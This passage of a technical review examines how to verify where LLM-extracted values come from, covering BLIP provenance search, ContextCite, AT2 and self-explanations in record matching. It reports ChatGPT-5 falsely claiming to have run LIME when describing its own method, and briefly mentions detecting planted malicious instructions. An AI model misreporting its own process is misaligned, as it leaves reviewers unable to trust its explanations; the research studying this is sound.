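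Some of that failure is unavoidable. In ordinary use, the passage usually agrees with the model's memory, so checking whether it supports the answer cannot reveal where the answer came from. In this experiment, however, none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 answers from memory still contained the number it gave. Comparing the numbers directly would have caught all 35, but the inference model missed the contradiction. This is a strong reason to compare digits exactly in an invoice pipeline, whatever other scorer it uses.

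Attribution by deletion did little better. Removing one passage at a time separated the groups at 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite, which removes many combinations of passages, reached 0.51 on the one model tested. Removing a passage may change very little when the model remembers the fact, because the memory acts like a second copy of the text. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79, but even they mainly measured what the model already knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the altered text for 191 of them.

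All these models are small by current standards. In about a quarter of cases, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reported the false number along with the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this, although such a warning is more useful to a reviewer than a citation.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) covers newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered scientific questions from passages that included irrelevant material. GPT-5.5's answers were the most relevant to the questions, but it scored only 0.417 out of 1 for "citation faithfulness". Despite its name, this metric measures whether the cited text supports the answer. The low score means that many of the citations fail Wallat and colleagues' first test, correctness, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Researchers could also run the test of changing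 a fact and asking again on the newest models, because it requires no access to a model's internals.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish that a citation reflects what the model used. It traces citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a group of internal components, and intervening in those components could make the model add a citation it had left out. For companies that rent a model, changing the source and checking whether the output changes remains the more practical test.

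### When a correct quotation is enough

For many fields, it doesn't matter how the model found the value. If the page prints "Total due 1,190.00", a clerk can approve the payment even if the model produced the number without reading it there. Requiring proof of the model's process would add work without making the payment more correct.

Memory is also less of a problem here than in general knowledge questions, because a model cannot reproduce the total of an invoice from memory if that invoice was not in its training data. In Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2% of the values it could produce without the passages, but only 2.9% of the others. On an invoice, the fields most at risk are those a model might have learned in training, such as the address of a large supplier or the standard rate of VAT.

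Showing reviewers the source can also save time. In Gosmar and Zenezini's system, reviewers see the document beside the extracted fields, with doubtful values highlighted. They take about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. This comparison does not isolate the effect of showing the source, but it suggests that checking can be quick when the evidence is in view.

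The clerk still needs to see enough of the page to judge the quotation. SafePassage prompts the model to quote the value with one or two neighbouring words. For the old balance, that might be "balance 1,910.00", which could be read as the amount due. The full line and the heading of the account box would make the mistake obvious. A quotation also can't show that no other passage overrides it. A contract may state a price in clause 4 and replace it in an amendment 60 pages later, and a quotation from clause 4 would still pass all of SafePassage's checks.

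Missing information is harder to support with a quotation. If an invoice has no order number, the correct output is null, and there is nothing to quote. When Zhang and colleagues had people check scanned forms, the checkers drew no box for 16% of the verified fields, mostly because the fields were blank. Quoting an unrelated line would only create false assurance. A record of which pages the model received, and a search of their text for words such as "order" and "PO", would be better evidence. A reviewer could then see whether the number was absent from the invoice or had been lost before the model could read it.

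Values that combine several parts of a document need more than one quotation. A lease may give its start date on page 2 and its 24-month term on page 9 but never state its end date. If the schema allows only one passage, a strict scorer will reject the correct end date, because neither passage is sufficient alone. The schema should include fields for both passages and the calculation, so that ordinary code can repeat it. This would verify the date even if the model had worked it out differently.

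A correct quotation helps least when the model is making a judgement. The people in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers when they had sources, but they were answering factual questions, which a source can settle. Suppose a model holds back the sample invoice, gives "unusual payment terms" as the reason, and quotes the line "payable within 7 days". The line exists, and the terms may well be unusual, but the model could still have held the invoice back because the supplier's name was unfamiliar. It would then also hold back that supplier's next invoice, with ordinary terms, and find another line to quote. Comparing the quotation with the page would not reveal this, but changing the terms to 30 days and running the model again might.

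## BLIP: finding the smallest text that reproduces an answer

Running the model again on only the quoted text can also test the quotation directly. If the model still returns the same value, that text is sufficient to produce it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) builds on this test with a search method called BLIP, which looks for a small part of a document from which the same model gives the same answer to the same question. BLIP needs only the model's ordinary output, so it also works with rented models.

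### Naming officers in police files

Lin and colleagues work with journalists and lawyers who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. One task is to extract the names of officers who used force. For a 35-page file, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, returned a single name. To check such answers, the journalists often read the whole file. An engineer on the project wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain", which made review seven times faster but missed some relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

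Asking the model for its sources was not reliable either. Lin and colleagues numbered the sentences of each document, asked a model which ones had contributed to its answer, and then repeated the question with only those sentences. On five sets of 500 questions, the named sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The passages most similar to the question, even when they made up a tenth of the document, reproduced the answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the question set.

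The prompt asked for sentence numbers without explanation. It is printed in the extended version of Lin and colleagues' paper but not in the published one. A model can fail this test even when it listed the decisive sentence, because it may have left out an earlier sentence that identified the company or person.

### Sufficient, minimal and strictly minimal text

Let T be the document, Q the question and L the model, so that A = L(T, Q) is the original answer. P is any selection of sentences from T, kept in their original order. The function I(A, A′) is true if A and A′ are identical or mean the same thing. A user can require an exact match for numbers and codes, while a language model judges whether free-text answers are equivalent.

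| Term | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable provenance | I(L(P, Q), A) is true | The selection alone reproduces the answer |
| Minimal provenance | Also, I(L(P without s, Q), A) is false for every sentence s in P | Removing any one sentence changes the answer |
| Strictly minimal provenance | Also, no smaller selection P′ within P reproduces A | Removing any group of sentences changes the answer |

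The idea of a minimal input is older than language models. Software developers used delta debugging to shrink bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages mostly irrelevant to the crash. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) gives the same definition of a minimal input under the name "1-minimal". Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, searched for small sets of input features that were enough for a model to reach the same decision with all other features missing.

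A minimal selection is not always the smallest one. Suppose a document has four sentences, and the model reproduces its answer only from sentence 1, from sentences 1 to 3, or from the full text. A search that has reached sentences 1 to 3 cannot remove any one of them without losing the answer, so it stops there, even though sentence 1 alone would have been enough.

Lin and colleagues define two properties that bear on this problem. A task is strongly monotonic if adding sentences never destroys a sufficient selection: whenever P reproduces the answer, so does every larger selection that contains P. A task is weakly monotonic if every sufficient selection P can grow into the full text one sentence at a time, by at least one route, without losing the answer on the way:

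P ⊏ Pᵢ₊₁ ⊏ Pᵢ₊₂ ⊏ … ⊏ Pₙ₋₁ ⊏ T

Here i is the number of sentences in P, n is the number in T, and ⊏ means "is part of". Lin and colleagues argue that in a weakly monotonic task, every minimal provenance is also strictly minimal. Suppose P is minimal but contains a smaller sufficient selection P′. In the chain that grows from P′ to P, the last selection before P is P without one sentence, and it reproduces the answer. But removing any one sentence from a minimal P changes the answer, so P′ cannot exist.

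The argument has a gap. The definition guarantees a chain from P′ to the full text, but that chain may not pass through P. With four sentences, for example, the sufficient selections could be {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. Each can be extended to the full text through a chain of sufficient selections, so the task is weakly monotonic. Yet {1, 2, 3} is minimal, in that removing any one sentence makes it insufficient, even though it contains the sufficient selection {1}. The conclusion holds for strongly monotonic tasks, because every selection between P′ and P is then sufficient. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten tool descriptions for AI agents, relies on a monotone test to reach the same conclusion.

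On three question sets, Lin and colleagues measured strong monotonicity at 88% to 94% on average, depending on the model, and weak monotonicity at 97% to 99%. Both tests were less strict than the definitions. For strong monotonicity, they added other sentences at random to a minimal selection 100 times and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The 94% is therefore the share of enlarged selections that kept the answer, not the share of tasks in which all of them would. For weak monotonicity, they looked for a chain from one minimal selection, whereas the definition requires one from every sufficient selection.

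### The two-phase search

Testing every subset of a document's n sentences would take 2ⁿ runs of the model. BLIP instead makes a rough cut and then refines it.

The first phase, pruning, divides the document into 20 blocks of equal size and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. The ranking can use a language model or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The bottom-up strategy gives the model the highest-ranked block, then the top two, then the top three, until the model reproduces the answer. The top-down strategy is a binary search that tests about half of the ranked blocks, then fewer if the model reproduces the answer and more if it doesn't. Both strategies put the selected blocks back in their original order before each test, because reordering them could change the meaning.

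If the answer needs k blocks, the bottom-up strategy has the model read 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 blocks in total. For 20 blocks, Lin and colleagues calculate that top-down reads between about 19 and 67, whatever k is. Bottom-up therefore reads fewer blocks than top-down when k is 5 or less, and more when k is 12 or more. The adaptive strategy starts bottom-up and switches to top-down if about eight blocks, roughly the midpoint between 5 and 12, have not reproduced the answer. In their tests, one to three blocks were usually enough, so the switch mattered mainly on a version of the data that they had weighted towards long selections.

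The second phase, refinement, removes sentences from what remains. The sequential strategy works backward from the last sentence, deleting each one whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. It repeats the pass until it can delete nothing more, because a sentence that was necessary may become unnecessary after other deletions. The exponential strategy tries to delete one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one after a failure. Lin and colleagues recommend it for ten sentences or more. Working from the end saves money because it leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged, and providers charge a half or a quarter of the normal price for text that the model has just processed.

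The pseudocode contains two errors that a developer would have to correct. The binary search can end on a set of blocks that has just failed, so the program should store the last set that worked. The loop that repeats the refinement compares two copies of the same selection, so it would stop before the second pass.

### The search on six lines of an invoice

Here is a short version of the sample invoice:

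1. Supplier and date
2. Account balance 1,910.00
3. Net amount 1,000.00
4. VAT 19% 190.00
5. Total due 1,190.00
6. Payable within 30 days

Suppose the model reads the total from line 5 when that line is present. Without line 5, it returns the account balance, and if that is missing too, it adds lines 3 and 4. On the full invoice, it answers 1190.00. The invoice is short enough to split into only three blocks of two lines. The ranking puts lines 1 and 2 first, then lines 5 and 6, then lines 3 and 4. Lines 1 and 2 rank highest because an account balance resembles an amount due.

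| Call | Lines the model receives | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1910.00 | Add the next block |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1190.00 | End the pruning phase |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 1190.00 | Delete line 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 1910.00 | Keep line 5 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 1190.00 | Delete line 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1190.00 | Delete line 1 |
| 7 | None | null | Keep line 5 and stop |

The result is "Total due 1,190.00", after seven calls beyond the original one. Call 4 repeats call 1, so a program that stored earlier answers would need only six. The adaptive strategy makes the same calls here. Deleting lines one at a time from the full invoice would also take seven calls, so BLIP saves no calls on a text this short with a poor ranking. If the ranking had put lines 5 and 6 first, four calls would have been enough.

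Lines 3 and 4 are a second minimal provenance, since the model can sum them to get 1190.00. Adding line 2 to the text changes the answer to 1910.00, so the task is not strongly monotonic. It is weakly monotonic, because if line 5 is added first, the answer stays at 1190.00 whichever lines are added next.

### Accuracy, size and cost

The savings are large on long documents. The scientific papers in the tests average about 9,000 tokens, and deleting one sentence at a time from them took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. The table gives the results for BLIP's adaptive strategy with embeddings and exponential refinement, using GPT-4o-mini. Costs in the table are relative to asking the original question once.

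| Question set | Average tokens | Text kept | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Many calls can cost little more than one because most contain only a small part of the document. The times exclude computing embeddings, which a company can do in advance.

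Lin and colleagues also report 100% accuracy, meaning that every selection reproduced the answer. BLIP guarantees this because it keeps only selections that pass that test, so the figure is not an independent finding. Sentences that models named reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time, which does show that the test rejects many plausible sources. Where answers are free text, the guarantee also depends on the model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. On 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences, the judges were right 90% to 97% of the time. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer during the search, it will probably accept it again when it measures accuracy.

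A better test used two synthetic sets of tables, about films and restaurants, where Lin and colleagues knew which rows determined each answer. BLIP's selection always included those rows and matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of questions. When models listed the rows themselves, they matched exactly for 58% to 83%. The correct rows did not depend on BLIP's test, so this result is evidence that the search finds relevant text. However, rows in a table are easier to separate than clauses in a contract, where one clause may define a term that another uses.

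The estimates of human effort are less informative. Lin and colleagues assume that a reviewer reads only the selected text if it reproduces the answer, and the selection plus the whole document if it doesn't, so BLIP's 3% to 12% is just the size of its selections. They also asked eight people to rate selections from four documents, including a police report and a financial document. BLIP averaged 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for retrieved passages, and participants thought it contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for retrieved passages. Without any selection, participants typically ran two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. These ratings suggest that people like short evidence. Testing whether it helps them catch wrong answers would require an experiment with planted errors.

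### Why sufficient text can still mislead

Text that is sufficient to reproduce an answer may not be the text that produced it. Suppose a second model adds the net amount and VAT when it has both, and otherwise reads the printed total. Given the selections in the table above, it would return the same seven answers, and BLIP would again select line 5. But on the full invoice, this model would get 1190.00 from lines 3 and 4, neither of which is in the selection. Lin and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that BLIP reverse-engineers how the model answered. Changing only the total on the full page, as Abbas and colleagues changed dates, would distinguish the two models, because only the first would return the new total.

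Text that is enough for the model to reproduce its answer may also be too little for a person to understand it. In the user study, one selection from a police report read "Involved officer: reporting officer", followed by a name. Participants could not tell whether this officer had used force or only written the report. BLIP also kept some text that readers did not need, such as a mention of Amazon that the model needed to interpret a sentence about the number of employees. Readers already knew which company the sentence meant.

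Lin and colleagues call a selection a true provenance if a person can use it to reach the same answer as the model, and they classify the ways BLIP can fail to find one.

| Type of failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No true provenance | The question is ambiguous | "The revenue of Amazon", without a period |
| No true provenance | The model's original answer is wrong | A total_due of 1910.00 |
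| Unstable provenance | A small selection is not meaningful evidence for this kind of task | The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the single number 3 reproduces it |
| Spurious provenance | The model misjudges a selection | It fails to answer from sentences that would be enough for a person |

BLIP is expected to work best for looking up, combining and reformatting facts, and for totals that only grow as the model reads more text. Negation, averages and limits such as "officers mentioned at most three times" cause problems. In the officer example, a selection with one mention of each officer on the list would reproduce the right answer but omit the evidence that none of them was mentioned more than three times.

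BLIP can also find a verifiable provenance for a wrong answer. If the model returned 1910.00 when given the full invoice, BLIP could select "Account balance 1,910.00" with the same guarantee as for a correct answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a paper's publication year, which the model can also find by accident in a reference to another paper. An extension of BLIP therefore searches for several minimal selections and lets a person judge them. Searching for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

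An answer of "no such clause exists" is harder still because, as with quotations, there is nothing to select. If a contract has no exclusivity clause and the model correctly answers "none", any part of the contract, or even an empty selection, will probably produce the same answer. The task is then strongly monotonic and the accuracy is 100%, but the minimal provenance is empty. This matters for contract review: by Lin and colleagues' count, 71% of their questions about contracts had yes-or-no answers, but they do not report separate results for "no".

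A short passage also cannot show that a list is complete. In the police file, it can support the one name the model returned, but other pages may name more people. A journalist would still have to search the rest of the file, or run the extraction on each section separately and compare the names.

### ContextCite and its successors

*ContextCite* answers a different question. Instead of finding one sufficient selection, it scores every sentence, and like LIME it takes the scores from a simple formula fitted to many altered copies of the input. It represents a selection by a list v, in which vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. If p(v) is the probability of the original answer given that selection, the formula approximates its log-odds:

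log(p(v) / (1 − p(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The software tests 32 or more random selections that include each sentence with probability one half. It then chooses the weights w that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which sets most weights to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty lets the software score 98 sentences from 32 runs, but the scores then depend on the assumption that few sentences matter. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out the same difficulty in conversations with a median of 77 sentences, where 64 runs could not determine all the weights on their own.

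Suppose that, for the same six-line invoice and the first model, the log-odds of 1190.00 are +4 (about 98%) when the model has what it needs and −4 (about 2%) otherwise. A fit to all 64 selections, without the penalty, gives a base value b of −3.5 and weights of +7 for the total, +1 each for the net amount and the VAT, −1 for the account balance, and 0 for the other two lines. The negative weight usefully identifies the balance as a distraction, which BLIP's result does not. But for the net amount and the VAT alone (lines 3 and 4), the formula predicts −3.5 + 1 + 1 = −1.5 (about 18%), although the model would return 1190.00 almost every time. A linear formula cannot represent two lines that work only together, or only while a third is absent.

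On summaries and answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, *ContextCite* with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. When malicious instructions were hidden in the text, it ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Those models are old, but the test is still relevant to pipelines that read untrusted files. BLIP's experiments did not include *ContextCite*, although Lin and colleagues suggest using such scores to rank blocks in the first phase.

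*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the computation that *ContextCite* needs for each answer. Its method, AT2, scores sources using the model's attention weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. AT2 learns one coefficient θ per head, and a source's score is the sum of θ times that head's attention to it. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. The scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a separate formula to many deletions for every answer. For Phi-3.5-mini, they were also much better than plain averages of attention, which worked poorly on that model. AT2 requires access to the model's internal activity, so it suits an extraction model that a company runs itself.

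Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested *ContextCite* and three later methods on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Each question came with six passages. They measured whether a method's highest-scoring passages were sufficient and whether they were necessary, using the share of correct answers a:

sufficiency = (a_top only − a_none) / (a_all − a_none)

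necessity = (a_all − a_without top) / (a_all − a_none)

On Qwen3-32B, the three passages that *ContextCite* ranked highest scored 0.78 for sufficiency but only 0.19 for necessity. The top three from *TracLLM* (2025), a method designed for long documents, scored 1.00 and 0.44. They helped the model as much as all six passages did, but the model kept more than half of that gain when it had only the other three. A selection like BLIP's can also be sufficient without being fully necessary, because each of its sentences is necessary only when the rest of the document is missing.

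Trinh and colleagues then trained the models on documents that contained half of the passages, and scored the passages again. The agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They treat this as a failure because a supporting passage still supports the answer. But if a model no longer needs a passage because it has learned the fact, a lower score may correctly describe its behaviour. It is harder to dispute their finding that no method did noticeably better than chance when they used the scores to guess whether the training documents had contained a passage. *ContextCite* did no better in Abbas and colleagues' test for answers from memory.

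The newest successor, described in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), estimates the effect of removing each token without a separate run for each. It is guaranteed to keep the error near ε with a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε, however long the document is, and the paper proves that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better. The guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly enough as tokens are gradually faded out. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, were consistent with this. Each run calculates gradients, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model. Even perfect estimates could miss a total that is printed twice, because removing one copy leaves the other, whereas BLIP would keep one of them.

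## Record matching: the model's own explanations against perturbation tests

BLIP and *ContextCite* run the model again, sometimes dozens of times, to explain one answer. Asking the model to explain itself while it answers adds almost no computation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared self-explanations with perturbation methods on record matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Perturbation methods change the input and check whether the output changes.

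Soon after extraction, an invoice pipeline has to match the supplier against the buyer's register, where it may already appear under an abbreviated name or an old address. A false match can send money to the wrong company, and a missed match can create a duplicate entry and lead to a double payment.

### Scores and a counterfactual in one response

The paper's example is a pair of camera records that the model judges to be different products:

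| | Model | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| First record | Nikon D850 | Full-frame CMOS |
| Second record | Nikon D750 | CMOS |

A feature attribution for this answer could score whole fields, with 0.7 for "Nikon D750", 0.6 for "Nikon D850", 0.2 for "Full-frame CMOS" and 0.01 for "CMOS". It could also score single words, with 0.8 for "D850", 0.6 for "D750" and 0.1 for "Full-frame". A counterfactual explanation would be that changing "D850" to "D750" would change the answer to a match.

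Teofili and colleagues had each model return one JSON object containing a yes or no, a table of scores and a table of changed values. If the model writes them in that order, the scores cannot have influenced the answer. The prompt explained what a score means but not how to calculate one, because the researchers wanted to test the explanations that models produce by themselves, not their ability to follow a given method.

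The study used three versions of the prompt. One gave only the instructions, one also asked for reasoning steps, and one added ten solved examples with their explanations. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. All three models are now behind the best available.

Seven of the ten datasets were public collections of products, beers and restaurants, which the models may have been trained on. The researchers therefore used another model to generate two more, of fictional books and car parts. They also built a stress test, FakER, with 105 text fields in each record.

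### How the study scores an explanation

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of fields from every pair, asked the model again whether the records matched, and measured its F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches that the model finds. The researchers repeated the test with 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of fields removed.

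Faithfulness is the area under the resulting curve. If the scores identify the fields the model relies on, matching performance drops sharply early on and the area is small, so lower values are better.

Suppose a buyer compares supplier records that each have ten fields, and removes one, five and then nine of the fields. One explanation ranks the VAT number and name highest, while another ranks the city and telephone number highest.

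| Share removed | F1, VAT number and name first | F1, city and telephone first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Each step is 0.4 wide, and the area of a step is its width times the average height:

VAT number and name first: 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 + 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.16

City and telephone first: 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 + 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.54

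The ranking that starts with the VAT number is the more faithful one, because the model stops finding matches once those fields are gone.

To test each counterfactual, the researchers made the change the model had proposed, asked again and checked whether the answer flipped. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that flipped the answer, so higher values are better. It does not account for the size of the change. Replacing the whole first record with a copy of the second would almost always turn a "no" into a "yes", but it would not show a clerk why the model had judged the original records not to match.

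### Results for the models' own explanations

These are the average areas for scores on whole fields:

| Model | Instructions only | With reasoning steps | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The perturbation methods CERTA and LEMON averaged below 0.1. For scores on single words, the models' own explanations averaged 0.13 to 0.29.

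The highest average in the table depends on one odd value. With reasoning steps, Llama scored 0.90 on the restaurant records, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 under the other two prompts. If that score is right, Llama kept matching restaurants almost perfectly even as nearly all the fields were removed. Without that value, its average falls from 0.32 to 0.25, still far above the perturbation methods.

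The solved examples helped ChatGPT-5 and Llama most. But those examples contained scores, so a model could learn from them that, for instance, product numbers usually get a high score. Its rankings would then improve even if they did not reflect how it had reached the particular answer being explained.

The rankings also shifted with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of fields and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

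tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four fields make six pairs, so two rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a tau of 0.33. The average tau between Claude's rankings under different prompts was close to this, at 0.31 to 0.37. For ChatGPT-5 it was 0.61 to 0.66, and for Llama it ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 depending on which prompts were compared.

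Some of this variation may be legitimate. A model that writes reasoning steps may decide differently from one that answers at once, and both rankings could then be faithful. But the scores may not mean the same thing after a buyer changes the wording of a prompt.

Scores for fields and scores for words barely agreed. To compare them, the researchers averaged the word scores within each field and ranked the fields by the result. The correlation between this ranking and the one based on field scores averages 0.07 to 0.15 across the ten datasets, depending on the model and prompt. The paper's own row of averages is even lower and does not match the columns above it.

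This result is less damaging than it looks, because averaging a field's word scores hides a single decisive word. If only the model number matters in a ten-word product title, and it scores 0.8, the title averages 0.08 and ranks below a one-word brand field that scores 0.1. CERTA has the same problem. Its correlation between fields and words is 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude, according to a preprint of the study by Teofili and colleagues.

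Counterfactuals did better. When Claude proposed changes to whole fields, 79% to 83% of them flipped its answer. For changes to single words, the figures were 75% to 78% for Claude, 73% to 78% for ChatGPT-5 and 62% to 71% for Llama. All thirty published field results, across every dataset and prompt, are identical for ChatGPT-5 and Llama. At least one set must be a copying error, so neither is usable.

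About one in five of Claude's field counterfactuals therefore failed. A pipeline can identify these by making each change and rerunning the model. Suppose the model's explanation is that it would have matched the supplier if the postcode had been the same. If it still answers "no" when the postcodes match, the pipeline should not show the clerk that explanation.

Teofili and colleagues also compare the scores with the counterfactual, which needs no further data. They add up the scores of the fields that the counterfactual changes and divide by the total. In the camera example, the counterfactual changes "Nikon D850", so the result is 0.6 / 1.51, or about 0.40. A low value means that the counterfactual changes something the model scored as unimportant. The study doesn't make clear how often this happens. The researchers write that agreement was low for ChatGPT-5 and higher for Claude, but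 their printed field averages are 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude.

### Explanations of wrong answers

A reviewer needs a faithful explanation most when the model has made a mistake, so Teofili and colleagues compared the explanations of right and wrong answers. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the areas differed by at most 0.05. For Claude, the area was 0.47 larger on wrong answers with plain instructions and 0.48 larger with reasoning steps, which the researchers read as a large loss of faithfulness. Adding solved examples cut the gap to 0.09. The researchers suggest that hard cases may cause both the wrong answers and the less coherent scores, or that the model may be rationalising after the fact.

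The test may also make faithful explanations of wrong answers look bad. The study does not state how it scored those answers, but in the main test F1 compares the model's answers with the truth. Suppose Claude wrongly keeps two records of one supplier apart because the addresses differ, and gives the address the highest score. Removing the address then makes Claude answer "yes", which is correct. F1 rises and the area grows, which counts against the explanation even though it was faithful.

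If the researchers instead compared the new answers with the model's original ones, this problem disappears and their interpretation holds. The choice between these two scoring methods could reverse the finding. A company could settle the question for its own pipeline by removing the top-scored field from each of a few dozen known errors and counting how many answers change.

### What the models wrote about their method

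The preprint contains an experiment that the published version leaves out. After a model returned its answer, scores and counterfactual, Teofili and colleagues asked it to describe precisely how it had calculated them. They collected 20 replies from each model.

ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME, and supplied the formulas. But LIME needs many runs of the model, and ChatGPT-5 had produced everything in a single response. In several replies, it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule. Llama named different methods for different records, including word overlap, absolute differences and giving every field a zero.

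Claude consistently described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and said that it had not run the full method. The rule gave positive scores to fields on which the records disagreed and negative scores to fields on which they agreed, with the size of each score based on general knowledge about which fields matter.

The researchers conclude that none of the models ran a formal attribution method, and that this is a root cause of the unreliable scores. The first conclusion is convincing, but the causal claim is weaker because ChatGPT-5 gave a false account and its scores were still about as faithful as Claude's. Claude's description is also a self-explanation, and no one tested whether it was true.

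If Claude did use this rule, it points to a flaw in the removal test. The researchers describe removing fields from the highest score to the lowest. When two records match, the evidence is the fields that agree. Claude's rule would give those fields negative scores, so the test would remove them last and the explanation would look unfaithful. Defining the sign of the scores in the prompt, or ranking them by absolute value in the test, would avoid this misunderstanding.

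### How CERTA and LEMON test the records

CERTA explains an answer by borrowing values from a third record. For the two cameras, where the answer is "no", it looks through the first record's source for a product that the model does match to the second record. Suppose it finds "Nikon D750" with the sensor "FX CMOS". It copies fields from this product into the first record and asks again:

| Fields copied into the first record | Answer |
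|---|---|
| Sensor | No |
| Model | Yes |
| Model and sensor | Yes |

A field's score is the share of the flips in which CERTA had changed that field. The model name was part of both flips and scores 1. The sensor was part of one and scores 0.5, although changing it alone did not flip the answer. The order of CERTA's scores is therefore more informative than their size. For the counterfactual, CERTA chooses the fields whose replacement flips the answer most reliably. It repeats the procedure with many third records so that the result does not depend on any single one. To explain a "yes", it takes replacement values from records that the model does not match.

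*LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) adapts LIME to pairs of records because deleting text can explain a match but does little to explain a non-match. Suppose a model compares two camera records, one containing "D850" and the other "D750", and answers that they don't match. Deleting "D850" would not change the answer, so the word would score close to zero even though it was the reason for it.

LEMON therefore also inserts words from one record into the other. Adding "D850" to the second record makes a match more likely, and LEMON reports this gain as the word's "attribution potential". It explains each record separately while holding the other fixed, because the simple formula that LIME fits works poorly when both change at once. It starts with single words and, if their effects are too small to account for the decision, tries groups of two, four and more.

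Barlaug also tested whether LEMON helped people find a small change that would flip the answer. With LEMON's explanations instead of ordinary LIME's, their success rate rose from 54% to 64% for matches and from 15% to 49% for non-matches. The matching programs in his experiments were much smaller than today's language models.

The method's weakness is that it has to run the matching program many times. For each record and each size of word group, LEMON makes 500 to 3,000 altered copies. One pair therefore needs at least 1,000 runs, and finding the best place for inserted words takes more. This usually takes a few seconds with a small program, but with a rented language model, a buyer would pay for every run.

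### How fair the comparison is

CERTA's counterfactuals had a validity of 1.00 for every dataset and model. Like BLIP's perfect accuracy, this score follows from the method, because CERTA keeps only changes that flip the answer.

MINUN, another perturbation method in the study, edits one record step by step towards the other until the answer flips, using heuristics to find a short sequence of edits. With Claude, its validity was 0.91 for fields and 0.89 for words. Claude's own counterfactuals scored 0.79 to 0.83 for fields and 0.75 to 0.78 for words. The gap is smaller than with CERTA, and MINUN still has an advantage because it uses the model's answers during its search, while the model had only one attempt. A fairer test would give the model feedback when a proposed change failed and let it try again, with the same number of runs as MINUN.

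As with occlusion on page layouts, the faithfulness test favours LEMON because both the method and the test delete parts of the input. CERTA's result is more persuasive because CERTA replaces values with real ones from other records, yet it still outperformed LEMON in a test based on deletion.

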